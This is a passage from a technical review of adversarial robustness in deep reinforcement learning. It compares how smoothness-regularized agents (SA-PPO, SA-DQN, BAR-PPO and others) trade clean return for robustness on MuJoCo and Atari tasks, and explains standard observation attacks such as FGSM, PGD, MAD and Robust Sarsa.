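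Even the HalfCheetah loss is small compared with the losses from an older defense. Before smoothness penalties, the usual approach was to attack the agent's observations during training in the hope that it would adapt. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, PPO's clean return fell to 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2d and 234 on Humanoid, and none of those agents learned to walk properly.

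### Atari games

SA-DQN loses little clean return on the games where it can be compared with a vanilla agent. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. In BankHeist, the player drives through a maze robbing banks.

| Game | Vanilla DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 (0%) | 21.0 (0%) |
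| Freeway | 34.0 | 33.9 (0%) | 30.0 (−12%) |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 1,245 (−5%) | 1,235 (−6%) |

Pong scores can't show an improvement, because 21 is the highest possible score. On Freeway, the convex agent scored 30 in all 50 episodes, four crossings fewer than the unregularized agent, but convex relaxation could be used to prove that no perturbation within the budget would change any of its actions. The agent trained with a gradient search lost no crossings, but none of its actions could be proven robust in this way.

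In RoadRunner, the fourth game, SA-DQN scored much higher with the convex relaxation solver (44,638 on average) than with the gradient search (34,032). Scores in this game vary so much between episodes that a 50-episode test estimates the convex agent's average only to within about 2,000 points, so it would miss a loss of 4%.

Attacking half of the frames during training again reduced clean return more. The clean score fell to 10.1 on Pong and 25.4 on Freeway, and the agent earned only 22,944 on RoadRunner.

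### The regularization weight

The clean return of a regularized agent depends on the weight $\kappa$, and a large enough weight will make any agent perform badly. In Zhang and colleagues' Hopper experiments, the reported SA-PPO agent uses a weight of 0.03 and earns 3,705, which is 17% more than vanilla PPO. At a weight of 1.0, the largest they tried, clean return drops to 1,436, which is 61% below the reported agent and 55% below vanilla PPO.

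However, weights are not comparable across tasks. The Ant agent that lost 25% was trained with a weight of 0.003, a tenth of the weight used for a Hopper agent whose return rose. SA-PPO's penalty grows with the number of joints and measures shifts in the action relative to the policy's noise, so the same weight $\kappa$ can constrain two robots' policies very differently. SA-DDPG penalizes the shift itself, and its candidate weights for the larger tasks ranged from 30 to 1,000.

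Adjusting the weight automatically doesn't remove the problem. In their paper on regularization bounds, Andam and colleagues trained RaC-SA, a variant of SA-PPO that raises the weight when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen fraction of clean return and lowers it otherwise. Its clean return was 2% higher than that of their fixed-weight SA-PPO on HalfCheetah, 6% lower on Walker2d and 36% lower on Hopper (2,276 compared with 3,555). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this adjustment, because RaC-SA also faces the full perturbation budget from the start of training, while the fixed-weight agent's budget grows gradually.

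### SGLD compared with convex relaxation

The 2020 results show no consistent difference in clean return between convex relaxation and gradient search. Relaxation should reduce clean return more at the same weight, because it overestimates the penalty and gradient search underestimates it. For SA-PPO, SGLD, a gradient search, gave the higher clean return on Walker2d (by 9%) and Humanoid (by 3%), but relaxation was 5% ahead on Hopper. For SA-DDPG, relaxation was ahead on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Reacher, with a 37% lead on Walker2d. On Atari, relaxation reduced clean return more than gradient search did on Freeway, and much less on RoadRunner.

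It's hard to conclude much from these differences, partly because the original SGLD code scaled its noise incorrectly, which probably gave the 2020 SGLD agents a weaker penalty early in training than the formula prescribes. Their clean returns are valid measurements of the agents the code produced, but poor evidence about SGLD as a method. The Atari comparison doesn't have this problem, because SA-DQN used ordinary projected gradient descent.

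### Clean returns in the 2026 papers

For two papers from September 2026, Andam and colleagues retrained agents with the main regularizers, using new code and a newer version of the simulated tasks. Their papers on adversarial importance sampling and regularization bounds list the same figures for SA-PPO, Radial and WocaR-RL, so these are one set of measurements. The regularization bounds paper adds results for the two combinations with the SA penalty.

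| Task | SA-PPO | Radial | Radial + SA | WocaR-RL | WocaR-RL + SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,555 | 3,487 | 2,877 | 3,317 | 3,147 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 3,114 | 4,588 | 6,403 | 4,800 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 4,054 | 5,272 | 5,666 | 4,786 |

Neither paper reports the clean return of vanilla PPO, so a percentage loss can't be calculated directly from them. The nearest substitute is to compare SA-PPO with the other robust agents. Among the eleven methods in the two papers, SA-PPO has the highest clean return on Hopper, the third highest on Walker2d and the seventh highest on HalfCheetah, where it is 17% below the best. The order is the same as in the earlier papers, where SA-PPO gained clean return on Hopper, neither gained nor lost on Walker2d, and lost on HalfCheetah.

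WocaR-RL allows a slightly better estimate. When trained without the SA penalty, its HalfCheetah and Walker2d agents lose nearly all their return under attack, as one would expect of a vanilla agent. If their clean returns are also close to a vanilla agent's, SA-PPO lost about 13% of its clean return on HalfCheetah and 4% on Walker2d. The 2021 result also showed a loss on HalfCheetah, but a much larger one of 49%. The SA-PPO agent with the small loss on Walker2d also gained little robustness, since its return falls to 401 under the worst attack.

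On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, adding the same penalty to both agents raised Radial's low clean return by 30% and 47%, respectively, and lowered WocaR-RL's high clean return by 16% and 25%. The two combined agents ended within about 10% of each other in both tasks. On Hopper, both agents had high clean returns without the penalty, and adding it lowered both.

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper trains agents with memory against a learned attacker, both with and without a smoothness penalty. Adding the penalty changed clean return by −6% on Hopper, −2% on Walker2d, −5% on Ant and +7% on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah agent with the penalty reached 6,157, so a smooth policy can earn more on that task than the SA-PPO agent's 3,632, although it trained for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for SA-PPO.

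### Tuning and selection

Several choices in these experiments shift the measured loss, and they don't all push in the same direction.

SA-PPO used training settings tuned for vanilla PPO, and only $\kappa$ was tuned for SA-PPO itself. For Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues took the settings from earlier researchers' search for the best vanilla agent. For Ant and HalfCheetah, the settings came from the 2021 paper's own search, also for vanilla PPO, over learning rates and the bonus for random exploration. Reusing vanilla settings favors the vanilla agent, because a learning rate that suits an unpenalized agent may not suit a penalized one. The gain on Humanoid is therefore more convincing, and the losses on Ant and HalfCheetah are less so. Andam and colleagues searched over learning rates and $\kappa$ together, and their SA-PPO agent's return on HalfCheetah was 35% higher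 than that of the 2021 agent. The new code and task version may account for some of that difference.

In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues also chose the weight $\kappa$ without regard to clean return. They trained 21 agents for each candidate weight between 0.000001 and 1, and kept the weight whose median agent did best under its worst attack. The reported loss in clean return is therefore the loss at the most robust setting. Suppose one weight gives a return of 6,000 clean and 2,900 under attack, while another gives 3,600 and 3,000. Under this rule they would choose the second, although few users would give up 2,400 points of clean return to gain 100 under attack. They don't report the clean returns at the other weights on HalfCheetah, so another weight may have lost much less clean return.

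Andam and colleagues, by contrast, first discarded agents with poor clean returns, then chose among the rest by return under attack. The first step might have excluded an agent like the 2021 HalfCheetah one. This selection rule alone could explain part of the difference between a 49% loss and one of roughly 13%.

The measured loss also depends on how returns are averaged. The Zhang papers report the ordinary mean over episodes, while Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the episodes. For example, a robot that earns 6,000 in 80 of 100 episodes, but falls early and earns 1,000 in each of the other 20, would have a mean of 5,000 and an interquartile mean of 6,000, because all 20 falls are in the worst quarter. If smoothness prevents occasional falls, the interquartile mean won't show that benefit.

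### One agent for each method

Reinforcement learning gives different results each time it runs, even with identical settings. The spread that the Zhang papers report beside each return is between episodes of a single trained agent, so it does not measure how much the return would vary between training runs.

To deal with this, the 2021 paper ranks the 21 agents from each setup by their lowest return under four of its attacks and reports the middle one. This is a sensible way to avoid picking a lucky agent when measuring robustness, but it works less well for clean return, because the agent in the middle for robustness can be anywhere in the ranking for clean return. Suppose training runs give clean returns spread evenly between 3,000 and 5,000, unrelated to robustness. If one agent represented each method, two methods with this same spread would differ by 667 points on average, or 17% of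 the typical return. Averaging the clean returns of all 21 agents for each method would reduce the average difference to about 140 points. SA-DDPG's results have the same weakness, since each comes from the agent with the median return under attack among 11 runs.

Clean return also varies within a single training run. Zhang and colleagues tested one of their combined agents on Hopper after each fifth of training, and its clean returns were 3,440, 1,161, 3,013, 3,569 and 3,291. Had training stopped at two fifths, the agent would have appeared to have lost much of its clean return in exchange for robustness.

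The Ant result is also odd because the SA-PPO agent's clean return was 4,292, but it earned 4,986 under uniform random noise. The difference is about eight times the sampling error, and random noise shouldn't help a walking robot that much. If the clean return were 4,986, the loss on Ant would be 12% instead of 25%. The 2021 paper also gives SA-PPO a higher return with noise on Walker2d (4,867, against 4,487 without it), probably because the clean figure came from the 2020 agent and the noisy one from a new agent. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the agent earned between 3,589 and 3,632 both without an attack and under the weaker attacks, so its low clean return is certainly real for that agent.

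Vanilla PPO on Humanoid also earned a higher average return with random noise (5,648) than without it (5,271). Its returns without noise varied widely, which suggests that a few bad episodes pulled the average down. Using the higher figure as the baseline reduces SA-PPO's gain from 21–26% to 13–17%.

For Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 agents with each method in the 2020 paper. They plotted the spread of returns and reported a consistent improvement over the baseline in some environments, giving Humanoid as the example. The gain on Humanoid is therefore the best supported. The 11% to 17% gain on Hopper is small enough that it could arise by chance when comparing two single agents.

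### When the penalty improves clean return

Zhang and colleagues claimed in 2020 that a robust policy noticeably improves performance without an attacker "in a number of environments". They associated the gains with tasks that have high-dimensional states, such as Humanoid and Ant. The 2021 results don't fit that explanation. SA-PPO lost 25% on Ant and 49% on HalfCheetah, whose state is the same size as Walker2d's.

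The quality of the vanilla agent explains more. On Ant, vanilla DDPG earned only 1,487 and the penalty raised its return by about half, while vanilla PPO earned 5,687 and the penalty lowered its return by a quarter. This happened even though the DDPG agents trained for a larger perturbation budget. SA-DDPG still earned only 40% of what vanilla PPO did. On Walker2d, the penalty raised DDPG's return from 1,870 to 4,540, close to the 4,620 that PPO earned without it, while PPO's return fell to 4,487 with the penalty. Radial and WocaR-RL show the same pattern on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

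Some of this pattern may be a statistical artifact. A vanilla agent with an unusually low return was partly unlucky, so almost any second agent would beat it, even without a smoothness penalty. Likewise, almost any second agent would do worse than a vanilla agent with an unusually high return. Chance matters most for vanilla DDPG on Walker2d, whose return varied between episodes by three quarters of its average. It matters least on Humanoid, where both solvers produced a gain and repeated training runs supported it.

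The evidence therefore supports the claim where ordinary training is unreliable or stops well short of what the task allows. It doesn't show that smoothness regularization preserves clean return in general, because regularized agents usually earn less than a strong vanilla agent. The reported loss ranges from a few percent to about half, and the upper end comes from one HalfCheetah agent whose penalty weight was chosen only for robustness. A firmer estimate would need equally tuned vanilla and regularized agents, with results averaged over all training runs. Andam and colleagues' code library already includes vanilla PPO, but their paper reports only its training time, not its reward.

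## Why clean return is lost and how far it can be recovered

A robust agent can lose clean return for two reasons. The best policy under attack may differ from the best policy without an attack, in which case robustness requires some loss. It may also be that one policy is best in both conditions but training fails to find it, so a better algorithm could recover the loss. Failed training explains the largest losses on the robot tasks. However, the proof that one policy is best in both conditions needs an assumption that those tasks don't meet.

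### When the goals conflict

In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can fail when there is an attacker. In some processes with an attacker, no deterministic policy does at least as well as a certain random policy from every state (Theorem 3). In some, no memoryless policy, random or deterministic, is best from every state (Theorem 4).

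The three-state example proves both theorems. Six of its eight deterministic policies stay after some observations and move on after others, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong action and these policies earn nothing. Always staying fails from $S_1$, and always moving on earns only about 33 from each state, while a policy that flips a coin earns 50 from every state.

The example also shows how much clean return an agent can lose by being robust. This attacker can show the agent the same state forever, so under attack no policy can do better than the best one that ignores its observations. For an agent that starts in $S_1$, that policy stays with probability about 0.9 and earns about 61. If all three starting states are equally likely, always staying is best and earns 67 on average. An agent that trusts its observations earns 100 in both cases when nobody attacks.

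A best policy under attack therefore exists once the starting conditions are fixed, but it still loses a third or more of the clean return because the attacker can make states that call for different actions look alike.

### An assumption that removes the conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, rule that situation out. Let $Q^*$ be the action-value function of the best ordinary policy. Their consistency assumption is that, for every true state $s$ and every allowed observation $\hat{s} \in B(s)$,

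$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s}, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a)$$

In other words, a false observation never depicts a state that calls for a different action. The best ordinary policy $\pi^*$ then acts correctly whatever the attacker shows it. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\tilde{V}_{\pi^*}(s) = V_{\pi^*}(s) \ge V_\pi(s) \ge \tilde{V}_\pi(s)$$

where $\tilde{V}$ is the value under the optimal adversary. The last step holds because the attacker can always leave the observation alone. So $\pi^*$ is best both with and without an attack.

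Ordinary agents are fragile even though they train toward $\pi^*$. Li and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training keeping the average error in $Q$ small but not the largest error. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the attacker's budget is 0.05. A network that is wrong only on intervals of width 0.0001, spaced 0.05 apart, is wrong in 0.2% of states and plays almost perfectly without an attacker. But from every state, the attacker can reach one of these intervals. Correcting the errors there would make the agent robust without lowering clean return. The paper's algorithm, CAR-DQN, is meant to do this by training on an approximation of the largest error.

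In a longer version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the assumption a rule for the attacker. They define a restricted decision process in which the attacker may show only observations with the same best action as the true state. They argue that this process differs negligibly from the unrestricted one.

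### How much the assumption settles

Taken literally, the assumption that the best action doesn't change within a distance of $\epsilon$ is very strong. If the possible states form one connected region, a chain of such short steps links any two of them, so the same action must be best everywhere and the agent wouldn't need to observe anything.

Li and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that exceptions are rare. These states lie within $\epsilon$ of a tie between actions or a jump in $Q^*$, and the paper estimates their volume as around $\epsilon^d$ for a state with $d$ numbers. That estimate fits isolated points, but the boundary between two regions with different best actions is normally a surface. If the best action switches halfway along one side of a cube with sides of length 1, the states within $\epsilon$ of the switch fill a volume of $2\epsilon$ in any number of dimensions. At $\epsilon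 = 0.05$ that is 10% of the cube, while $\epsilon^d$ for the 11 numbers in Hopper's state is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

Volume also doesn't reflect where the agent spends its time. An agent that balances a pole keeps it close to upright nearly all the time, which is where the best push changes direction.

A better argument that the goals are compatible is that choosing wrongly between actions of nearly equal value loses little return. Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes the value $Q^*$ of any action by at most $L$. An agent that takes the best action for a false observation within $\epsilon$ of the true state then loses at most $2L\epsilon$ at that step, and at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If the best value is 100, $L$ is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, an attacker can reduce the return of the best ordinary policy by at most 10. This argument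 needs no consistency assumption, and it allows a serious conflict only where values change steeply, as at the edge of a cliff.

Smoothness and clean return probably conflict little on Atari. The games have few actions, and two screens that require different actions usually differ by many brightness levels in some pixels, so a change of one level seldom turns one screen into the other. SA-DQN's small losses in clean return are consistent with this.

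Neither version of the theory covers the robot tasks, because both assume a finite set of actions. A walking robot's best torque usually shifts a little with every change in its state, so the assumption that a false observation leaves the best action unchanged fails nearly everywhere. The argument from mistakes that lose little return still applies, but $L$ may be large for a robot that can fall.

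### Training against the strongest attacker

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues tested whether training can find a policy that performs well both with and without an attacker. They compared ordinary PPO, SA-PPO, their own method BAR-PPO, and worst-case training, which maximizes return while the strongest available attacker alters the observations. They trained 17 agents per method, reported the median, and used six attacks, including two learned attackers. Each cell below gives clean return, then worst-attack return.

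| Task | Vanilla PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training cut clean return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. (These are the paper's percentages; the returns for Walker2d give 55%.)

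Li and colleagues attribute the losses to poor stationary points. A stationary point is a policy where the gradient of the training objective is zero, so gradient-based training stops there even if a much better policy exists. In the restricted process, ordinary and worst-case training have the same best policy. But the strongest attacker sharply lowers the objective wherever a policy is fragile. This creates valleys of low objective values between robust policies, and an agent separated from the best policy by a valley can't reach it through small improvements. In a toy process with two states and two actions, training ended at a poor stationary point from about a third of starting policies.

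The toy process proves that such traps can exist, but not that they caused the losses on the robots. The returns under attack are stronger evidence. Worst-case training directly optimizes return under attack, yet BAR-PPO finished with a higher worst-attack return on all four tasks and a much higher clean return. Better policies therefore existed that worst-case training didn't find, and the clean return it lost wasn't necessary for the robustness it achieved. All these worst-attack returns are upper estimates, so a stronger attack could still narrow BAR-PPO's lead.

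Worst-case training has the agent earn its reward from corrupted observations, while SA-PPO uses true observations and penalizes unsteady actions. SA-PPO did not show the large losses of worst-case training in the same experiment. Its clean return was 14% above vanilla PPO's on Hopper, 5% above on Walker2d, 5% below on HalfCheetah and equal on Ant. The HalfCheetah difference is about the size of the sampling error. The much larger losses in the 2021 results for HalfCheetah and Ant therefore look specific to those agents and their tuning.

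A heavily penalized agent may also get trapped standing still, because a robot that hardly reacts to its observations incurs almost no smoothness penalty. This could happen if learning to walk raises the penalty before it raises the reward. It would be consistent with the collapse of SA-PPO on Hopper at the largest regularization weight, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

### BARPO, a two-level method

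BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization) weakens the attacker used in training. At the inner level, a search finds the allowed observation that most changes the agent's action distribution, measured by KL divergence. At the outer level, the agent learns to maximize reward while acting on those observations. SA-PPO uses the same inner search, but it subtracts the size of the change from its objective rather than training the agent to do well in spite of it.

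An attacker that picks the observation that changes the action most doesn't always pick the most harmful one, so it should leave shallower valleys in the objective. On its own, the two-level method raised clean return over worst-case training by 75% on Hopper, 104% on Walker2d, 156% on HalfCheetah and 113% on Ant. Return under the worst attack also rose, by 4% to 209%. Clean return was still about 28% below vanilla PPO on HalfCheetah and 32% below on Ant.

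BAR-PPO closes most of that gap by adding a weighted version of the ordinary PPO objective to the two-level one. On some tasks, this lowered return under the worst attack, from about 3,470 to 2,699 on Walker2d and from about 3,330 to 3,181 on HalfCheetah.

The ordinary objective accounts for most of the recovered clean return, even without the two-level method. When Li and colleagues added it to plain worst-case training, clean return on HalfCheetah rose from 1,412 to 4,997, while worst-attack return stayed at about 1,090. Both returns rose on Hopper and Walker2d. Only Ant showed a trade-off, with clean return recovering fully while worst-attack return fell from 1,648 to 1,185. The two-level method mainly adds robustness. Compared with worst-case training plus the ordinary objective, BAR-PPO's worst-attack return is 8% to 193% higher, while its clean return is 11% higher on Walker2d and up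 to 7% lower elsewhere.

BAR-PPO's clean return is 5% higher than SA-PPO's on Hopper and 1% higher on HalfCheetah, but 3% lower on Walker2d and 6% lower on Ant. Its return under the worst attack is higher in all four environments, by 4% on Hopper, 20% on Ant, 120% on HalfCheetah and 171% on Walker2d. SA-PPO had little clean return left to recover in this experiment, so BAR-PPO could improve mainly on robustness.

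If the consistency assumption held on these tasks, the best policy would earn as much under attack as without one. Under attack, BAR-PPO keeps from 36% (Hopper) to 66% (HalfCheetah) of its clean return. The experiment can't show whether better training would close the remaining gap or whether clean return and robustness conflict at that point.

### Learning the regularization weight

A fixed regularization weight may be too high for some stages of training and too low for others. In their paper on regularization bounds, Andam and colleagues replace it with a limit on the loss under attack:

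$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerated loss as a share of its return. The weight $\lambda$ becomes a Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking the limit that training adjusts as it goes. After each batch, with $C$ as the estimated loss under attack and $\nu$ as a step size,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|)\}$$

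In principle, the penalty weight falls once the estimated loss is below the limit, so an agent that is already steady enough should not give up more clean return to become steadier.

The limit is hard to meet because $C$ comes from the loose theoretical bounds. For RaC-SA, the version built on the SA penalty, $C$ is about $20{,}000R_{\max}$ times the average total variation distance at a discount factor of 0.99. Since $|J|$ is at most $100R_{\max}$, a tolerance of 20% requires a distance below 0.001. The certified limits for the 2020 SA-PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d imply distances above 0.2. Unless the distance for RaC-SA agents is about 200 times smaller, they will exceed the limit and the weight will keep rising throughout training. To keep the large constant from overwhelming the reward, Andam and colleagues rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the reward's gradient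 before applying $\lambda$.

HalfCheetah is the only task where all three versions of the method improved clean return. The table shows the change relative to the corresponding fixed-weight method that includes the SA penalty. RaC-Radial uses the bound for Radial. RaC-Mono requires the worst-case return to keep improving, so its closest counterpart is WocaR-RL with the SA penalty.

| Task | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial | RaC-Mono |
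|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | +2% | +12% | +11% |
| Walker2d | −6% | +22% | −8% |
| Hopper | −36% | −9% | −12% |

Robustness improved more, but not in every environment. RaC-SA raised SA-PPO's worst-attack return from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah and from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d, but lowered it slightly on Hopper. It added about 19 minutes to 2.2 hours of training.

The method doesn't remove manual tuning either. The reported RaC-SA agents use a tolerance of 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. Each performed best of the three values tried under Robust Sarsa, an attack that learns a value function for the victim and follows its gradient. Using 50% instead of 10% on Walker2d would have cut the return under that attack from 4,858 to 1,679.

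### Pruning the network

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) combines pruning with the SA-PPO penalty. It uses the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices to bound how fast the policy's output can change with its input. Setting a weight to zero never increases a matrix's size, so pruning a fixed network never loosens the resulting bound on the loss under attack.

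This result doesn't fully support the paper's title, because a tighter upper bound on the slope doesn't imply a steadier agent. Suppose two hidden units both output $x$, and the final layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, so no attack can change it. Pruning one of the final layer's weights lowers the bound on the slope from 2 to about 1.4, but raises the actual slope from 0 to 1.

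The experiments covered Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with five training runs each. Pruning began after a quarter of training and increased gradually. HalfCheetah agents kept their clean return with up to about 70% of the weights removed. On Hopper, robustness rose up to about 40% pruning, after which falling clean return outweighed the gain, and on Walker2d it collapsed beyond 50%. At the best pruning level for each task, return under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of an unpruned SA-PPO agent.

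Pedley and colleagues chose that pruning level because it had the best average of relative clean return and relative return under attack, so part of the gain may be noise in the measurements. They tested against random noise, two gradient attacks and Robust Sarsa, but not against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They measured everything relative to SA-PPO, so the results show that pruning can add robustness with little loss of clean return, but not how much of the clean return lost by SA-PPO it recovers.

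### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Another response to overly strong training attacks is to scale each attack to the situation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from badly corrupted observations, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing.

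The method sets a target for the return that a policy adapted to an attack must still be able to earn. The target is the best value under the strongest attack within reach, plus a chosen share of the difference between that value and the best clean value. If the best value is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, and the share is 0.6, the target is $20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 68$. A network estimates the return at 40 attack sizes, and the method finds the largest size that meets the target. It then samples training attacks around that size, including some stronger ones.

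If the strongest attacks would destroy all reward, attacks scaled in this way preserve the ranking of actions, so the best clean policy remains the best under these attacks. Like the restricted process of Li and colleagues, this makes the goals of clean return and robustness agree by limiting the attacker, but an attacker at test time may exceed that limit.

Schott and colleagues fine-tuned an agent already trained on HalfCheetah with SAC (soft actor-critic), another algorithm for continuous actions. A share of 0.6 worked best. The resulting agents had higher returns, with and without attacks, than agents trained with attacks of random size. Agents trained with one fixed attack size did well mainly at that size. The evidence comes from one task and three training runs, with gradient-based attacks. The method is a form of adversarial training, and the main comparisons don't include a smoothness-regularized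 agent.

### Delaying the penalty

The simplest idea is to let the agent learn the task before penalizing unsteady actions. SA-DDPG and SA-DQN did this in 2020. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applied it to four agents that share one policy and must reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. Its SA-PPO penalty has zero weight for the first 5% of training, rises steadily over the next 15% and then stays constant.

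Clean success, the share of agents that reach their goals, rose from 95.8% with ordinary PPO to 96.7%, and success in the worst of 21 attack settings rose from 2.5% to 59.2%. With 30 episodes of four agents each, the clean difference is a single agent reaching its goal, so the result shows no loss in clean success but is too small to show a gain.

It also provides little evidence about the delay itself, which Ahmed didn't test separately. Training started from a PPO agent already fully trained on the task, and the method added attacked observations, a second smoothness term and selection of the saved agent by its performance under attack.

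Another experiment in the same paper suggests a different way that clean return can be lost. Ahmed trained a copy of the robust agent to keep the same preferred action under random noise, using situations the original agent had visited. Clean success fell from 96.7% to 57.5%. Ahmed attributes the drop to the copy reaching situations the original had never met, where it had no correct action to imitate. When the agent instead trained with the same smoothness term on situations it reached itself, clean success was 95.0% and the worst result under attack rose to 77.5%.

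## How gradient attacks and learned attackers work

Attacks on a fixed victim differ in their objective at each step, and above all in whether that objective accounts for later steps.

### Attacks on the preferred action

The simplest attacks come from image classification. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) measures how a loss $L$ changes with each coordinate of the observation, then moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

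$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

Huang and colleagues brought this method to reinforcement learning in 2017, using a loss that rises as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely. For a DQN agent, the attacker first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities.

Tiny changes to pixels can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose an agent's preferred action leads by 0.2, and changing any single pixel from black to white would change that lead by 0.01. Changing one pixel by one brightness level changes the lead by about 0.00004. But if the attacker moves all 7,056 pixels of an 84-by-84 screen by one level, each in the harmful direction, the changes add up to 0.28, so the agent takes a different action.

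This calculation assumes that the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed box. In a real network it varies, so a single large step can miss the most harmful observation. PGD, the search that some SA-DQN agents use in training, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against vanilla DQN agents, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level. The agents lost every point of Pong, and their scores fell from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist.

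DQN agents seem to be easier to fool than image classifiers. Sun and colleagues tried to force randomly chosen wrong outputs from a Pong agent and from a classifier with a similar network. With a budget of 0.005 and 100 steps of PGD, they succeeded every time against the agent but only 15% of the time against the classifier. They attribute this partly to training. A classifier learns to give the correct label a wide lead, while a DQN agent only learns accurate Q-values, which may be nearly equal for the best two actions. SA-DQN addresses this weakness by penalizing narrow leads.

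An attack on the agent's preferred action does not account for which action the agent takes instead. If the second-best action is almost as good, the attack can succeed at every step and still reduce the agent's return very little.

### The critic attack and its correction

Pattanaik and colleagues proposed a more selective attack in 2018. It looks for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest value, according to a critic, which is a network that estimates $Q$. In its corrected form, each step is

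$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \text{proj}\big(\hat{s}_k - \eta\, \nabla_{\hat{s}_k} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}_k))\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection returns the result to the allowed box. The first argument of $Q$ is the true state $s$, which stays fixed during the search. The false observation affects only the action.

The original version used $Q(\hat{s}_k, \pi(\hat{s}_k))$, with the false observation in both places. The search could therefore lower the estimate by finding an observation that looked like a bad situation, even though the victim's real situation hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues corrected the formula in 2020 and found that the attack worked better.

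The original attack can help the victim. Suppose, for example, that $Q(s,a) = 5s + a$, the victim's action is $-2s$, the true state is 1 and the budget is 0.1. Without an attack, the action is −2 and its value is 3. The corrected attack shows the victim a state of 1.1, so the action becomes −2.2 and its value in the true state drops to 2.8. The original attack minimizes $5\hat{s} - 2\hat{s} = 3\hat{s}$, so it shows the victim a state of 0.9. The action becomes −1.8, and its value in the true state rises to 3.2.

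PPO raises a different problem because its critic estimates only the value of a state, $V(s)$, not of an action. The usual workaround is to find the observation with the lowest $V(\hat{s})$, but this has the same flaw as the uncorrected formula and is a weak attack on PPO agents. In the 2020 experiments, it lowered vanilla PPO's return on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,589, and the return on Humanoid was slightly higher under attack than without it.

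Even with the right kind of critic, the attack can fail if the critic's gradients are inaccurate. The agent's own critic was trained to help the agent learn and may be inaccurate for actions the agent rarely takes. A failed critic attack is therefore weak evidence that the agent is robust.

### Maximal action difference

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, also from the 2020 paper, needs no critic. It searches for the observation that most changes the agent's action distribution, measured by KL divergence. For a PPO agent, this is the same maximum that SA-PPO penalizes in training, so the attack uses the same noisy search, SGLD, to move away from the true observation, where the gradient is zero.

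MAD measures how much an action changes, but not how much harm the change does. On Humanoid, it cut vanilla PPO's return from 5,271 to 1,140. On Walker2d, it cut the return only from 4,620 to 4,469, although an attack that estimated the value of the agent's actions easily defeated the same agent.

### Robust Sarsa

That other attack was Robust Sarsa (RS), which reduced the Walker2d agent's return to 914. Zhang and colleagues designed it to fix the critic attack by training a new critic for the fixed victim. The attacker runs the victim without interfering and records each state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$, next state $s'$ and next action $a'$. (These five symbols give the Sarsa algorithm its name.) The new critic then minimizes

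$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big(Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big)^2$$

The first sum trains each estimate to equal the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. This is standard value learning, and it works for any victim, including one trained without a critic. The second sum keeps the critic from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. $B(a_i)$ is a small box around the recorded action, for example 0.05 in each direction when actions run from 0 to 1.

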